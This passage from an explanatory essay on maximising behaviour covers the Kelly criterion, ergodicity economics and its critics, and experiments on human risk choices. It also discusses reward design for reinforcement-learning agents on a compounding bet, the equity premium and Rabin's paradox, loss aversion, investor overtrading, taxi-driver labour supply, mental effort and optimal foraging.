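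$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{W_n}{W_0} = \frac{h}{n}\ln(1+0.5f) + \frac{n-h}{n}\ln(1-0.4f)$$

As the number of rounds increases, the share of heads settles at one half. The growth rate along a single history therefore approaches

$$g(f) = \tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f) = \tfrac12\ln(1+0.1f-0.2f^2)$$

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth in one round. It is highest when $0.1-0.4f=0$, so she should stake 25% of her wealth, which makes her wealth grow by about 0.6% a round. At a stake of 50% the growth rate is zero, because a head multiplies her wealth by 1.25 and a tail by 0.8, which cancel out. If she stakes more than 50%, her wealth shrinks in the long run, even though the bet is in her favour.

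This rule is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956 while working at Bell Labs. In the long run, an investor who follows it will almost surely end up richer than one who stakes any other fixed fraction. But the rule doesn't remove the risk. After 100 rounds at 25%, the median investor has 1.86 times her starting wealth, but about 31% of investors have lost money. The mean is about 3.5 times the starting wealth, far below the mean of 131 times from staking everything.

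She also needs to know the odds to use the rule. If the chance of heads were 45% instead of 50%, the bet would still be slightly favourable, but the best stake would be only 2.5%. Someone who kept staking 25% would lose about 0.5% a round. No stock market investor knows the odds this precisely, so it is sensible to stake less than the formula gives. When the coin is fair, halving the stake to 12.5% lowers the growth rate by only about a quarter.

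### Bernoulli's answer

Kelly's stake maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so an investor with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would also stake 25%. Staking everything would lower her utility by about 0.05 a round on average, so she would not do it even once.

The bet is therefore a very good argument against maximising expected money, but not against maximising expected utility. Kelly's reasoning only applies over many rounds, whereas Bernoulli's investor stakes 25% whether she tosses the coin once or a thousand times.

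Other utility functions lead to other stakes. Economists often use a family of functions with one parameter, $\eta$, for how strongly a person dislikes risk:

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

At $\eta=0$ utility is money, and at $\eta=1$ it is the logarithm of money. The table gives the stake that maximises expected utility for an investor who cannot borrow, at four values of $\eta$.

| Risk aversion $\eta$ | Best stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth of a single history per round |
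|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (money) | 100% | 5% | −5.1% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 2 | about 12% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Each of these investors maximises the expected value of something, and none of them chooses inconsistently in this bet. They disagree about how much a very large fortune is worth. Even the investor in the first row, who is heading for ruin, makes no mistake by her own standard if she values a one in 60,000 chance of $117 million enough to accept that risk. Hardly anybody does, so maximising expected money is bad advice for nearly everyone.

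### Growth instead of expectations

Peters goes further and argues that people maximise the growth of their wealth over time, and that economists went wrong by averaging over many possible outcomes when each person experiences only one. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over one long history equals its expected value. Wealth in the repeated bet is not ergodic, and an investor who loses everything cannot make up the loss with gains from outcomes that did not happen.

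The quantity to maximise, on this view, depends on how wealth changes. Somebody choosing between a job that pays $12,000 a year and one that pays $2,000 a month compares dollars per unit of time, since wages add to wealth. Somebody choosing between savings accounts that pay 4% a year and 1% a month compares percentages, since returns multiply wealth. Peters writes the general growth rate as

$$g=\frac{\Delta v(x)}{\Delta t}$$

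where $v(x)=x$ if changes in wealth add up and $v(x)=\ln x$ if they multiply.

Suppose instead that heads always pays $50 and tails always costs $40, however rich the investor is. In Collins's simulation of this version, mean wealth after 100 rounds was $602 and the median was $600. A growth maximiser should take this bet every time, as long as she can survive a temporary debt, which more than half of the simulated people fell into at some point.

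Peters later applied the idea to insurance. Suppose that in each round a person has a 5% chance of losing 95% of her wealth. Her expected loss is 4.75% of her wealth, so any premium above that lowers her expected money. But without insurance her wealth shrinks by about 14% a round in the long run, so she is better off paying any premium below that. A large insurer can profit from the same contract. Peters presents this as an explanation of why both sides would sign. But Bernoulli's investor would pay the same premiums for the same mathematical reason.

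Peters acknowledges this overlap. His $v(x)$ takes the place of a utility function, and each growth rate corresponds to the change in some utility. In the standard theory, the function describes a person's tastes, so two people facing the same bet may reasonably stake different amounts. For Peters, it comes from the environment, so a person who looks timid in one setting may look bold in another without having changed. This is attractive if you share the worry, discussed in the previous section, that economists can choose a utility function to fit any behaviour, because a growth rate leaves them much less to choose.

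### Why fast growth may not be best

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the Kelly rule in papers from 1971 and 1979, long before Peters revived the question. He accepted that a Kelly investor will almost surely end up ahead of her rivals in the long run, but denied that this made the rule right for everyone.

The square-root investor in the table illustrates what he meant. She stakes 50% each round, and a Kelly investor stakes 25%. The Kelly investor is ahead in 69% of histories after 100 rounds, and in 96% after 1,000. But when the square-root investor does finish ahead, she can be far ahead. By her own utility function, 100 rounds at 50% are as good as multiplying her wealth by 3.5 for certain, while 100 rounds at 25% are only as good as multiplying it by 2.5. With more rounds this gap widens, even though she becomes more likely to finish behind. Since her goal is to maximise expected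 utility, she has no reason to switch to the Kelly stake just because it is almost certain to leave her with more money in the long run.

A supporter of the Kelly rule can answer that few people value huge fortunes as much as she does. That may well be true, but it is a claim about people's tastes, and Peters wanted an argument that didn't depend on them.

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) gives a more extreme counterexample. A person with $10,000 can either let it shrink to half a cent over three rounds or accept a gamble with a 99.9% chance of $10 million and a 0.1% chance of nothing. Almost anyone would take the gamble. A growth maximiser would choose the half cent, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no possible gain can offset.

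This is the strict priority on safety from the previous section, and it breaks the continuity axiom. Strictly logarithmic utility has the same defect, but expected utility theory allows other functions that treat zero wealth as very bad instead of infinitely bad. Peters could reply that nobody's wealth is ever really zero, since people have future wages and families. A growth maximiser would take the gamble at once if the bad case left her with one dollar. Still, it is a weakness in a theory of choice that a difference of one dollar, at odds of a thousand to one, can decide whether she takes the gamble.

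Doctor and colleagues also reject Peters's description of economics. They argue that averaging over outcomes requires only ordinary planning for things that may not happen, not parallel universes. Economists use the basic form of expected utility for single decisions and have other models for decisions made over time, such as how much to save at each stage of life. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, also sides with the economists, who know that betting once differs from betting a hundred times. The criticism seems fair, because although Peters found a real mistake in maximising expected money, Bernoulli had corrected it nearly three centuries earlier.

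Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, see ergodicity economics as the old growth-maximising approach with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that it is always incompatible with expected utility theory. Although the Kelly rule and logarithmic utility lead to the same stake, a long-run growth rate leaves out things that any sensible utility function includes. For example, a gift of a million dollars today would not change an investor's growth rate over an infinite future, so on a strict reading she should be indifferent to it.

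The dispute is about what happens over a finite time. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, take Ford and Kay to be saying that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They answer that uncertainty is large in the cases they study. In the repeated bet they are right, since 31% of Kelly investors are still behind after 100 rounds. But a person then has to decide how much a 31% chance of loss matters, and the growth rate alone gives her no basis for deciding, so she still has a use for a utility function.

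### The Copenhagen experiments

Experimenters can test whether people actually maximise growth by changing whether gains add to wealth or multiply it. If each person has a fixed utility function, their risk aversion $\eta$ should be the same in both cases. If people instead maximise growth, $\eta$ should be 0 when gains add and 1 when they multiply.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, ran this test in Copenhagen with 18 people, who lay in a brain scanner on two days. They started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and first learned by watching how each of several abstract images changed their wealth. On one day, each image added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other, each multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly one half to two. The participants then made 312 choices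 between pairs of gambles, where each gamble gave an even chance of one of two images. They did not see the results. At the end of the day, the researchers picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and paid out accordingly.

Risk aversion rose by an average of 1.00 from the day when gains added to the day when they multiplied, almost exactly as the growth theory predicts. The most likely values were about 0.15 on the first of these days and 1.15 on the second. The raw choices fit the theory less well. Meder and colleagues looked separately at the 25 choices a day where maximising expected money and maximising logarithmic utility favour different options. Participants made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time when gains multiplied and 49% of the time when gains added, though in the second case growth maximisers should have clearly favoured the choice that maximised expected money.

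Critics pointed out that the two days differed in other respects, such as the levels of wealth that participants saw while learning. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove these differences. The team, which included Peters, registered its design and analysis in advance. This time, participants could see their wealth at every moment, each choice changed it immediately, and their pay depended on how much they had at the end. The researchers recruited 68 people and analysed data from 58, excluding those who did not meet the entry criteria or had not learned the images well enough. Each remaining participant made 160 choices in each setting.

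All 58 people became more averse to risk when gains multiplied. The group estimate of $\eta$ was 0.10 in the adding game and 1.06 in the multiplying game. People who were more cautious in one game also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. So both the environment and personal taste affected the choices, but the environment had a much larger effect.

Other experiments fit the theory less closely. Skjold and colleagues describe one by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, in which people repeatedly bet part of their money on a biased coin. The average stake was about 15%, not far from the Kelly fraction of 20%, but stakes varied widely, even for the same person. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between bets with or without time pressure. Only those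 under time pressure became more cautious when gains were multiplicative. Growth maximisation may be an intuition that people override when they have time to think, but this result hardly suggests that it is a general rule of choice.

Collins calls the newer Copenhagen result strong but raises a problem with its interpretation. The estimates of 0 and 1 rest on the assumption that the money in the game is all the money a participant has. Suppose a participant has 1,000 kroner in the game and 100,000 in the bank, and can take an even chance of doubling or halving her game money. If she cares only about the growth of her game money, the gamble is worth nothing to her, because doubling and halving cancel out. If she cares about the growth of her total wealth, it is worth about 247 kroner, nearly its full expected value of 250. A person who maximised the growth of her total wealth should therefore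 have been almost neutral to risk in both games. The participants were not, so they must have considered the game money separately from the rest of their wealth.

Expected utility theory has the same difficulty if utility depends on total wealth. Meder and colleagues claim only that people can maximise the growth of in-game wealth under laboratory conditions. The experiments provide good evidence that people adjust quickly to the way gains accumulate, and that a single fixed utility function for game money does not describe them, but much less evidence about how people manage their pensions.

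### Programs that learn the same bet

Reinforcement-learning agents are a cleaner test in one respect, because the researcher specifies their reward. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, on the bet. The agent started with 100 units of money and chose what fraction to stake each round, and its reward was the change in its money. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers ran the agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, and the median final wealth was 0.00025 units.

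A constant stake of roughly 69% would explain the result. Staking everything would have left a median of about $10^{-21}$, so the agent had not learned to do that. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same agent a million times, nearly every run ended in ruin, but a very small number of huge wins raised the average wealth to about 48,000. The agent was therefore doing reasonably well as a reward maximiser.

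They then changed only the reward, from the change in money to the change in its logarithm:

$$\tilde r_t = \ln R_t-\ln R_{t-1}$$

Here $R_t$ is the agent's money after round $t$. The new agent finished with a median of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883, so the typical agent now made money. Both figures fit a stake of about 10%. That is too cautious, since the Kelly stake would have given a median near 50,000.

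The second agent is as much a reward maximiser as the first. Its rewards add up to the logarithm of its final wealth minus a constant, and PPO still optimises for their expected sum. The designer had chosen a bad reward for the first agent. Adding information to the state solved the problem of the car on two streets, but it would not have helped here, because an agent that knows exactly how much money it has still gets the highest expected money by staking all of it.

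*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), gives a different example. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points a trip on average and the safe route earns 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed and earn nothing more.

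The example shows why trips should not be judged separately, but it does not count against the standard objective, which is the expected *sum* of rewards. A robot that always goes through the crowd has an expected lifetime total of less than 9,000 points. Always taking the safe route has a higher expected total over 23 trips or more. Only a robot that plans for a short working life, or heavily discounts later trips, should prefer the crowd. In the coin bet, by contrast, a longer horizon makes staking everything look even better in expectation.

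An agent can't avoid this problem by maximising its average reward over an endless run, an established alternative in reinforcement learning. As the tutorial explains, this method still takes an expected value before it averages over time, so the rare lucky histories still dominate. Researchers have therefore developed methods that aim at growth more directly.

One of them, from the 2023 paper, learns the right transformation of the reward from data. The program measures how the variance $v$ of the changes depends on the total collected so far, then looks for a function $h$ that makes the changes equally variable at every level:

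$$h(x)=\int \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$$

In the coin bet, the changes are proportional to wealth, so $v(u)$ is proportional to $u^2$ and $h$ is a logarithm. Nobody has to specify that the gains multiply. However, the program needs a whole run of results before it can start, and in a more complicated task the right transformation might depend on what the agent is doing.

In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) avoid the first of these problems by estimating growth during learning. Their agent maximises a weighted mixture of expected reward and an estimated growth rate, which it calculates from a geometric mean over the last few steps. For most weights, its median scores were higher than an ordinary agent's in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. These are weak tests of the theory. In the pole task, the agent earns one point for each step it keeps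 the pole balanced, however many points it already has, so its rewards don't compound. The improvement there may come from some other effect of changing the reward.

The third method in the 2026 tutorial changes the training but not the reward. Agents that face a risky multiplying bet once per training episode learn to maximise expected money. If they face it many times per episode, they move towards the more prudent choice that maximises growth, even though the risky choice still has the higher expected value. They do so because they estimate that expected value badly. The histories that make the risky choice so profitable on average become so rare over many rounds that the agents hardly ever meet one in training, so they learn from results close to the typical one.

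## How people divide their money and working time

Households, unlike the agents in the coin bet, have no written-down reward, so an investor who avoids a profitable gamble may still be maximising her utility if she dislikes risk. But Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, cites Kenneth Arrow's proof that anyone who maximises the expected value of a smooth utility function will take at least a small stake in any bet with a positive expected gain. Over a small enough stake, the utility function is almost a straight line, so the risk matters much less than the expected gain. The maximising model therefore predicts that an investor who expects shares to earn more than a savings account will own at least a few, however much she dislikes risk, unless shares tend to fall just when she loses other income.

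In 2025, 56% of American families held shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. The other 44% held none. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, takes these numbers from the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), which reports on a survey the central bank runs every three years. Only 19% of families directly owned shares in individual companies. Half of those families held $30,000 or less, but the average was $524,300 because a few portfolios were very large.

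### Reasons to own no shares

The simplest explanation is that getting started takes time. A family with $3,000 in savings would gain $50 a year by putting $1,000 of it into a fund that earns five percentage points more than the bank. The time spent opening an account, learning what an index fund is and filling in the extra tax forms could easily be worth more than that. The economist Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in 2002 that a cost of only $50 a year would explain the choice of about half of the American households that held no shares.

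This hidden cost is consistent with maximisation, but it doesn't explain why some rich households stay out of the market, since the same five percentage points on $200,000 would come to $10,000 a year. Some of these households may expect shares to do no better than cash, or may not trust brokers. Even if they are wrong, they could still be maximising expected utility given what they believe. Because the theory puts few limits on which beliefs people can have, it is hard to refute with evidence about who owns shares.

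### The equity premium puzzle

Asset prices can also test the theory, because they show how much extra return investors demand for bearing risk. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott published the best-known test in 1985. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, while safe short-term securities returned less than 1%. This gap of about six percentage points is called the equity premium.

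Some premium is to be expected. Shares tend to do badly when the economy does badly, which is when people most need the money. But how large should it be? In the simplest version of the model, shares rise and fall exactly with consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services. The premium is then roughly

$$\text{premium} \approx \eta\,\sigma_c^2$$

where $\eta$ is the measure of risk aversion from the previous section and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of consumption growth, a measure of how much it varies from year to year. In Mehra and Prescott's data this was about 3.6 percentage points, so $\sigma_c^2$ is about 0.0013. An investor with logarithmic utility, for whom $\eta=1$, should demand a premium of about 0.13 percentage points. Even at $\eta=10$ the premium should be only 1.3 points. To get six, $\eta$ has to be nearly 50.

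Nobody seems to be that cautious. A person with $\eta=50$ would swap an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 a year for a guaranteed income of about $50,700. Even a person with $\eta=10$ would be very timid, accepting about $54,000.

Several proposed solutions still assume that people maximise reward. Investors may fear a rare disaster, such as a war or a depression worse than any in the data, in which case shares were riskier than the American record suggests. Or people's reward may depend on how much they consume relative to what they are used to, so that a small fall hurts a lot. Both explanations are reasonable, but the size of the feared disaster has to be estimated from something other than the premium, such as the history of other countries.

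### Rabin's theorem

Matthew Rabin found a problem for expected utility maximisation that, unlike the equity premium puzzle, doesn't depend on assumptions about markets and consumption. Many people would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. Suppose a person would refuse it at every level of wealth. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, and an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she is richer, then she must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount of money, however large.

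The proof compares what she could win with what she could lose. Let $r$ be the utility she would lose with her first $100.

Start with the gains. She refuses the bet, so the first $110 she might win is worth at most $r$. If she had won it, she would refuse the bet again, so the next $110 is worth no more than the last $100 of the first $110. That last $100 is worth at most 10/11 of the whole $110. Every further $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and an infinite gain is worth at most

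$$r\left(1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\cdots\right)=11r$$

Losses grow in the other direction. Losing a second $100 costs her at least $r$, because she is poorer by then. With $200 gone she would still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 matters at least as much as getting $110 back. Those dollars are worth at least as much each as the ones in the first $100 she lost, so the third $100 costs at least $1.1r$. The same step repeats every $200, and losing $1,000 costs at least

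$$2r\left(1+1.1+1.1^2+1.1^3+1.1^4\right)\approx 12.2r$$

Since 12.2 is more than 11, no prize can make up for an even chance of losing $1,000.

Rabin's argument works even if we know how someone would bet only below a certain level of wealth. Suppose she refuses to risk $100 for $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and assume only that extra dollars don't become more valuable to her above that. Rabin calculated that at $340,000 she would turn down an even bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours*, a post on a discussion forum, gives a smaller example in which Neville refuses to risk $50 for $55 until he has $20,000. When he has $15,000, he must also refuse to risk $1,500 for $150,000.

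Ordinary utility functions avoid these absurdities by making people almost indifferent to small risks. Someone with logarithmic utility accepts the $100/$110 bet whenever her wealth is above $1,100. A person with $100,000 would need an $\eta$ of about 90 to refuse it. So the curve that sensibly explains why people insure their houses can't also explain why they refuse small bets.

Readers of the forum post suggested other reasons for refusing. A stranger who offers good odds on a coin may know something about the coin, and a bet of 50 cents against 55 isn't worth the time it takes to think about. Both reasons explain many real refusals well and are consistent with maximisation. But they don't support the explanation Rabin criticised, that people refuse because of the curvature of their utility function.

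Another suggestion is that people treat a 50% chance of winning as if it were smaller. If they weight it at less than about 47.6%, they will refuse to risk $10 to win $11 even if every dollar is worth the same to them. Weighting probabilities this way violates the independence axiom. But giving up that axiom doesn't necessarily avoid Rabin's objection, because Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments also apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

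Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, separated these explanations by describing the same bet in two ways. In the first, a person receives €1,000 and then decides whether to risk €10 of it for an even chance of winning €11. In the second, she chooses between €1,000 for certain and an even chance of €990 or €1,011. Her possible final wealth is the same in both cases, so a theory based on final wealth predicts the same choice, whether or not it weights probabilities. But only the first description contains a loss. The researchers concluded from their experiments that people refuse such bets because they judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that neither the curvature of utility nor the weighting of probabilities played any part.

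### Losses, and how often people look

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people dislike losses much more than they like gains of the same size. This is loss aversion. In its simplest form, the value of a change $x$ in wealth is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ \lambda x & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is usually estimated at around 2. A person with $\lambda=2$ refuses to risk $100 for $110, since the loss counts as 200. She would happily risk $1,000 for $3,000. Loss aversion therefore allows for caution about small bets without absurd caution about large ones.

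It also helps with a puzzle Paul Samuelson described in 1963. A colleague of his refused a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200, but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises the expected utility of wealth cannot consistently make both choices if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Such a person would want to skip the last bet whatever happened in the first 99, so he would prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

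Rabin thought that the colleague was right about the hundred bets and the theory wrong. Together they have an expected gain of $5,000, with one chance in 2,300 of losing anything. A loss-averse person can easily make both choices. With $\lambda=2.5$, a single bet is worth

$$\tfrac12(200)-\tfrac12(2.5\times100)=-25$$

so he refuses it. Two bets together pay $400, $100 or −$200, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and are worth

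$$\tfrac14(400)+\tfrac12(100)-\tfrac14(2.5\times200)=+25$$

so he accepts them. This works only if he waits for both results before he looks. If he counts each toss separately, he gets −25 twice.

Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler applied this arithmetic to the stock market in 1995. Shares fall on many days and in a fair number of years, but much less often over twenty-year periods. An investor who checks often therefore sees more losses and demands a higher return to put up with them. Benartzi and Thaler calculated that the historical premium is about what loss-averse investors would demand if they judged their portfolios roughly once a year, even if they were saving for a retirement decades away. Experiments support the mechanism. In 1997 Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and Alan Schwartz had students divide money between a fund that behaved like shares and one that behaved like bonds. By the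 end, students who saw the results of every simulated month put about 41% into the share fund, while those who saw only yearly results put in about 70%.

The investor may have a different reward, or she may be making a mistake. If every loss on a statement hurts, her reward includes that pain, and she may be right to pay to avoid it. But she could avoid much of it for free by looking less often. Rabin also notes evidence that people like a series of bets more when they see the combined odds accurately. A person who changes her mind after seeing those odds seems to be correcting a mistake. It is harder to call her choice a mistake if she has seen them and still can't bear to watch her savings fall.

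People may also hold odd portfolios because managing them takes time and attention, which is consistent with maximisation. A saver who never adjusts her pension may lose less money than the time needed to manage it is worth to her. But inattention makes the equity premium harder to explain, because an investor who rarely checks her portfolio rarely sees a loss, and so should accept a lower return on shares.

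### Investors who trade too much

Other investors give their portfolios a lot of attention and would do better giving them less. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. The households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $26,900 in the market and about $19,100 in the most active traders' accounts.

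Before costs, households that traded often earned about the same returns as those that traded seldom, so commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices account for most of the difference in their returns after costs. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean attribute the heavy trading to overconfidence. An investor who overrates her own information expects to profit from trades that, on average, don't cover their cost.

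Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha re-examine whether low returns show that households are irrational. The average household in the sample turned over 75% of its portfolio every year. Some trades are sensible, such as selling shares to pay for a new roof, but few households would need to trade that much to cover such expenses. Some may trade for fun, which would make enjoyment part of the reward. On a $50,000 account, the most active traders would have given up about $3,250 a year for that enjoyment, compared with holding the market. Telling them this figure would test whether they think the enjoyment is worth the money. If they then stopped, it would be hard to maintain that they had been buying entertainment. Such heavy trading is the most convincing case of a mistake in the evidence on investing, so it counts against the claim that investors behave as if they maximise.

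### Taxi drivers and the daily target

Working time is simpler to divide than a portfolio, at least for people who choose their own hours. Many New York taxi drivers used to lease a cab for a shift at a fixed fee, keep the fares and go home when they liked. Some days are much busier than others, and one good day barely changes a driver's lifetime wealth. A driver who wants the most money for his hours should therefore work longer on busy days and stop early on slow ones.

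Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock and colleagues reported the opposite in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997). They used drivers' trip sheets to estimate an elasticity, which is the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. It was clearly negative in two of their three samples. For inexperienced drivers it averaged about −1, as you would expect from people who stop each day once they have earned a fixed sum.

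A target like that costs a driver money. Suppose he can earn $40 an hour on a busy day and $20 on a slow one, and always stops at $240. He works 6 hours on the busy day and 12 on the slow one, and earns $480 in total. If he worked 9 hours each day, he would earn $540 for the same 18 hours. If he worked 12 hours on the busy day and 6 on the slow one, he would earn $600.

Henry Farber doubted the finding. One difficulty is that researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by its hours. If a trip sheet overstates the hours, it also understates the hourly earnings, and this error alone makes long days look badly paid. Camerer and colleagues had tried to correct for it by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber instead looked at each moment when a driver could have stopped. Among 21 drivers, the decision depended mainly on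 how many hours they had already worked, and little on their income so far. In a 2008 paper, he allowed each driver to have an income target and found that the target would have to shift so much from day to day that it was of little use for predicting when the driver would stop.

Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015) used far more data than his earlier work, drawing on electronic records of all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher, whether or not the increase was predictable. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed responded more as they gained experience. This suggests that income targeting is a beginner's mistake, and that experienced drivers come close to maximising partly because they learned to and partly because drivers who didn't learn tended to leave.

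But some evidence for an income target remained. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Neil Thakral and Linh Tô tested whether it matters when in a shift a driver earns his money. It shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about income and leisure, because an extra $50 buys the same things whenever he earned it. They found that an unexpected gain late in the shift made drivers more likely to stop, and that the effect faded for money earned earlier. Their explanation is that the reference point adapts. After a good morning, the driver comes to expect a good day, so by the evening the morning's extra money no longer feels like a gain, though a recent windfall still does.

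This explains much of the dispute. When a day is busy from the start, the driver comes to expect higher earnings and keeps working, as Farber found. If he gets a burst of fares near the end, he earns more than he expected and goes home, much as Camerer and colleagues had supposed. Tiredness might also explain why he stops, since a busy hour may be more tiring than a quiet one, and trip records show when a passenger was in the cab but not how tired the driver was. If tiredness isn't the reason, the driver's reward seems to depend on how the day compares with what he had come to expect. This reward differs from income and leisure, though researchers can only infer it from when he stops.

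### What mental effort costs

Tiredness is hard to explain, especially in mental work. Doing sums burns hardly more energy than daydreaming, yet the sums become unpleasant and people want to stop. An influential theory held that self-control uses up a limited resource, but the main evidence for it has replicated poorly. When 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment in 2016, with more than 2,000 participants, they found an effect close to zero.

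Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth and colleagues offered a different account in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013). An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative a person gives up when she chooses something. Attention and working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for sums limits their use for other tasks. The researchers propose that the brain continually compares the value of the current task with the value of the next-best use of these capacities, and that a person experiences the result as a feeling of effort, which pushes her to switch.

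Suppose ten minutes of exam revision are worth 5 units to a student and ten minutes of daydreaming are worth 2, so revision is the better use of her attention. If ten minutes on a phone are worth 4 units and somebody puts one on her desk, revision is still better, but she now gives up 4 units to do it instead of 2. It should therefore feel harder, even though the questions are the same. If the phone is worth 6 units, she should pick it up. The theory that mental effort uses up a limited resource doesn't obviously explain why a phone would make algebra more tiring.

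This is a hidden-cost account, and it also claims that the brain actually compares the options and that effort is what the comparison feels like. In this model, the comparison can be wrong. If the student's feelings give too little weight to an exam next month, she will pick up the phone and regret it.

Kurzban and colleagues published their paper with 30 commentaries. One of them, *Maximising utility does not promote survival* (2013), objects that there is no reason to expect people to adjust their effort to opportunity costs if maximising utility doesn't help them survive. This objection is fairly weak by itself, because a rough comparison of alternatives could be useful without maximising anything. The commentary's better objection is that tasks usually get harder the longer people do them, but there is no reason for the value of the alternatives to rise predictably with repetition. The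 phone, for example, is no more amusing in the third hour than in the first. A defender could answer that the task is worth less by then, or that hunger and unanswered messages have built up. Those answers may be right in particular cases, but they have to hold in nearly every case to explain why nearly every demanding task becomes tiring.

In another of the commentaries, Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick preferred a simpler view, that mental control is a burden in itself, whatever else the person could be doing. A 2022 experiment by Antonius Wiehler, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gives this some support. People who spent more than six hours on hard memory and attention tasks ended with more glutamate, a signalling chemical, in part of the prefrontal cortex than people who spent the same time on easy versions. They also became more inclined to choose rewards that came quickly and took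 little effort. Both groups had given up the same alternatives outside the laboratory, so the difference between them is hard to explain with a theory in which only the alternatives matter. Supporters of Kurzban's theory could reply that the easy tasks left more attention free for daydreaming. Testing this would require measuring the value of the daydreaming, and nobody has a good way to do that.

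## How animals divide time and energy, and what natural selection favours

The value of the alternatives an agent gives up is easier to measure in an animal looking for food, because a biologist can count how much food the animal gets each minute and how much it could have got elsewhere. Suppose a bird eats berries from bushes that are some distance apart. It finds berries quickly at first, then more slowly as it strips the bush. If it leaves each bush too early, it spends most of the day flying, and if it leaves too late, it spends the day searching nearly bare branches.

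In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov worked out when such an animal should leave. According to his marginal value theorem, it collects food fastest if it leaves a patch when the current yield there falls to the average yield for the whole habitat, counting travel time. Let $g(t)$ be the food the bird gets from $t$ minutes in a bush, and $T$ the flying time between bushes. Its average yield is

$$R(t)=\frac{g(t)}{T+t}$$

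and this is highest when

$$g'(t)=\frac{g(t)}{T+t}$$

The left side is the yield of the bush at the moment the bird leaves, and the right side is the average.

Suppose the bird eats a share $g(t)=t/(1+t)$ of a full bush's berries in $t$ minutes, and the flight between bushes takes 4 minutes. The condition then simplifies to $t^2=4$, so the bird should leave after 2 minutes. It has eaten two-thirds of a bush in 6 minutes, including the flight, which averages one-ninth of a bush per minute. The bush it is leaving also yields one-ninth per minute at that point. If the bushes were 9 minutes apart, the bird should stay for 3 minutes.

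### Staying too long

Animals usually respond to such changes in the direction the theorem predicts, staying longer in richer patches and when the next patch is further away. Their exact timing fits the theorem less well. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reviewed 26 studies that tested it. Animals departed from the prediction in 23 of them, and in 19 of those they mostly stayed too long. Bluegill sunfish stayed on average between 4% and 157% longer than predicted, although 11 of 12 starlings in one laboratory left at the predicted time.

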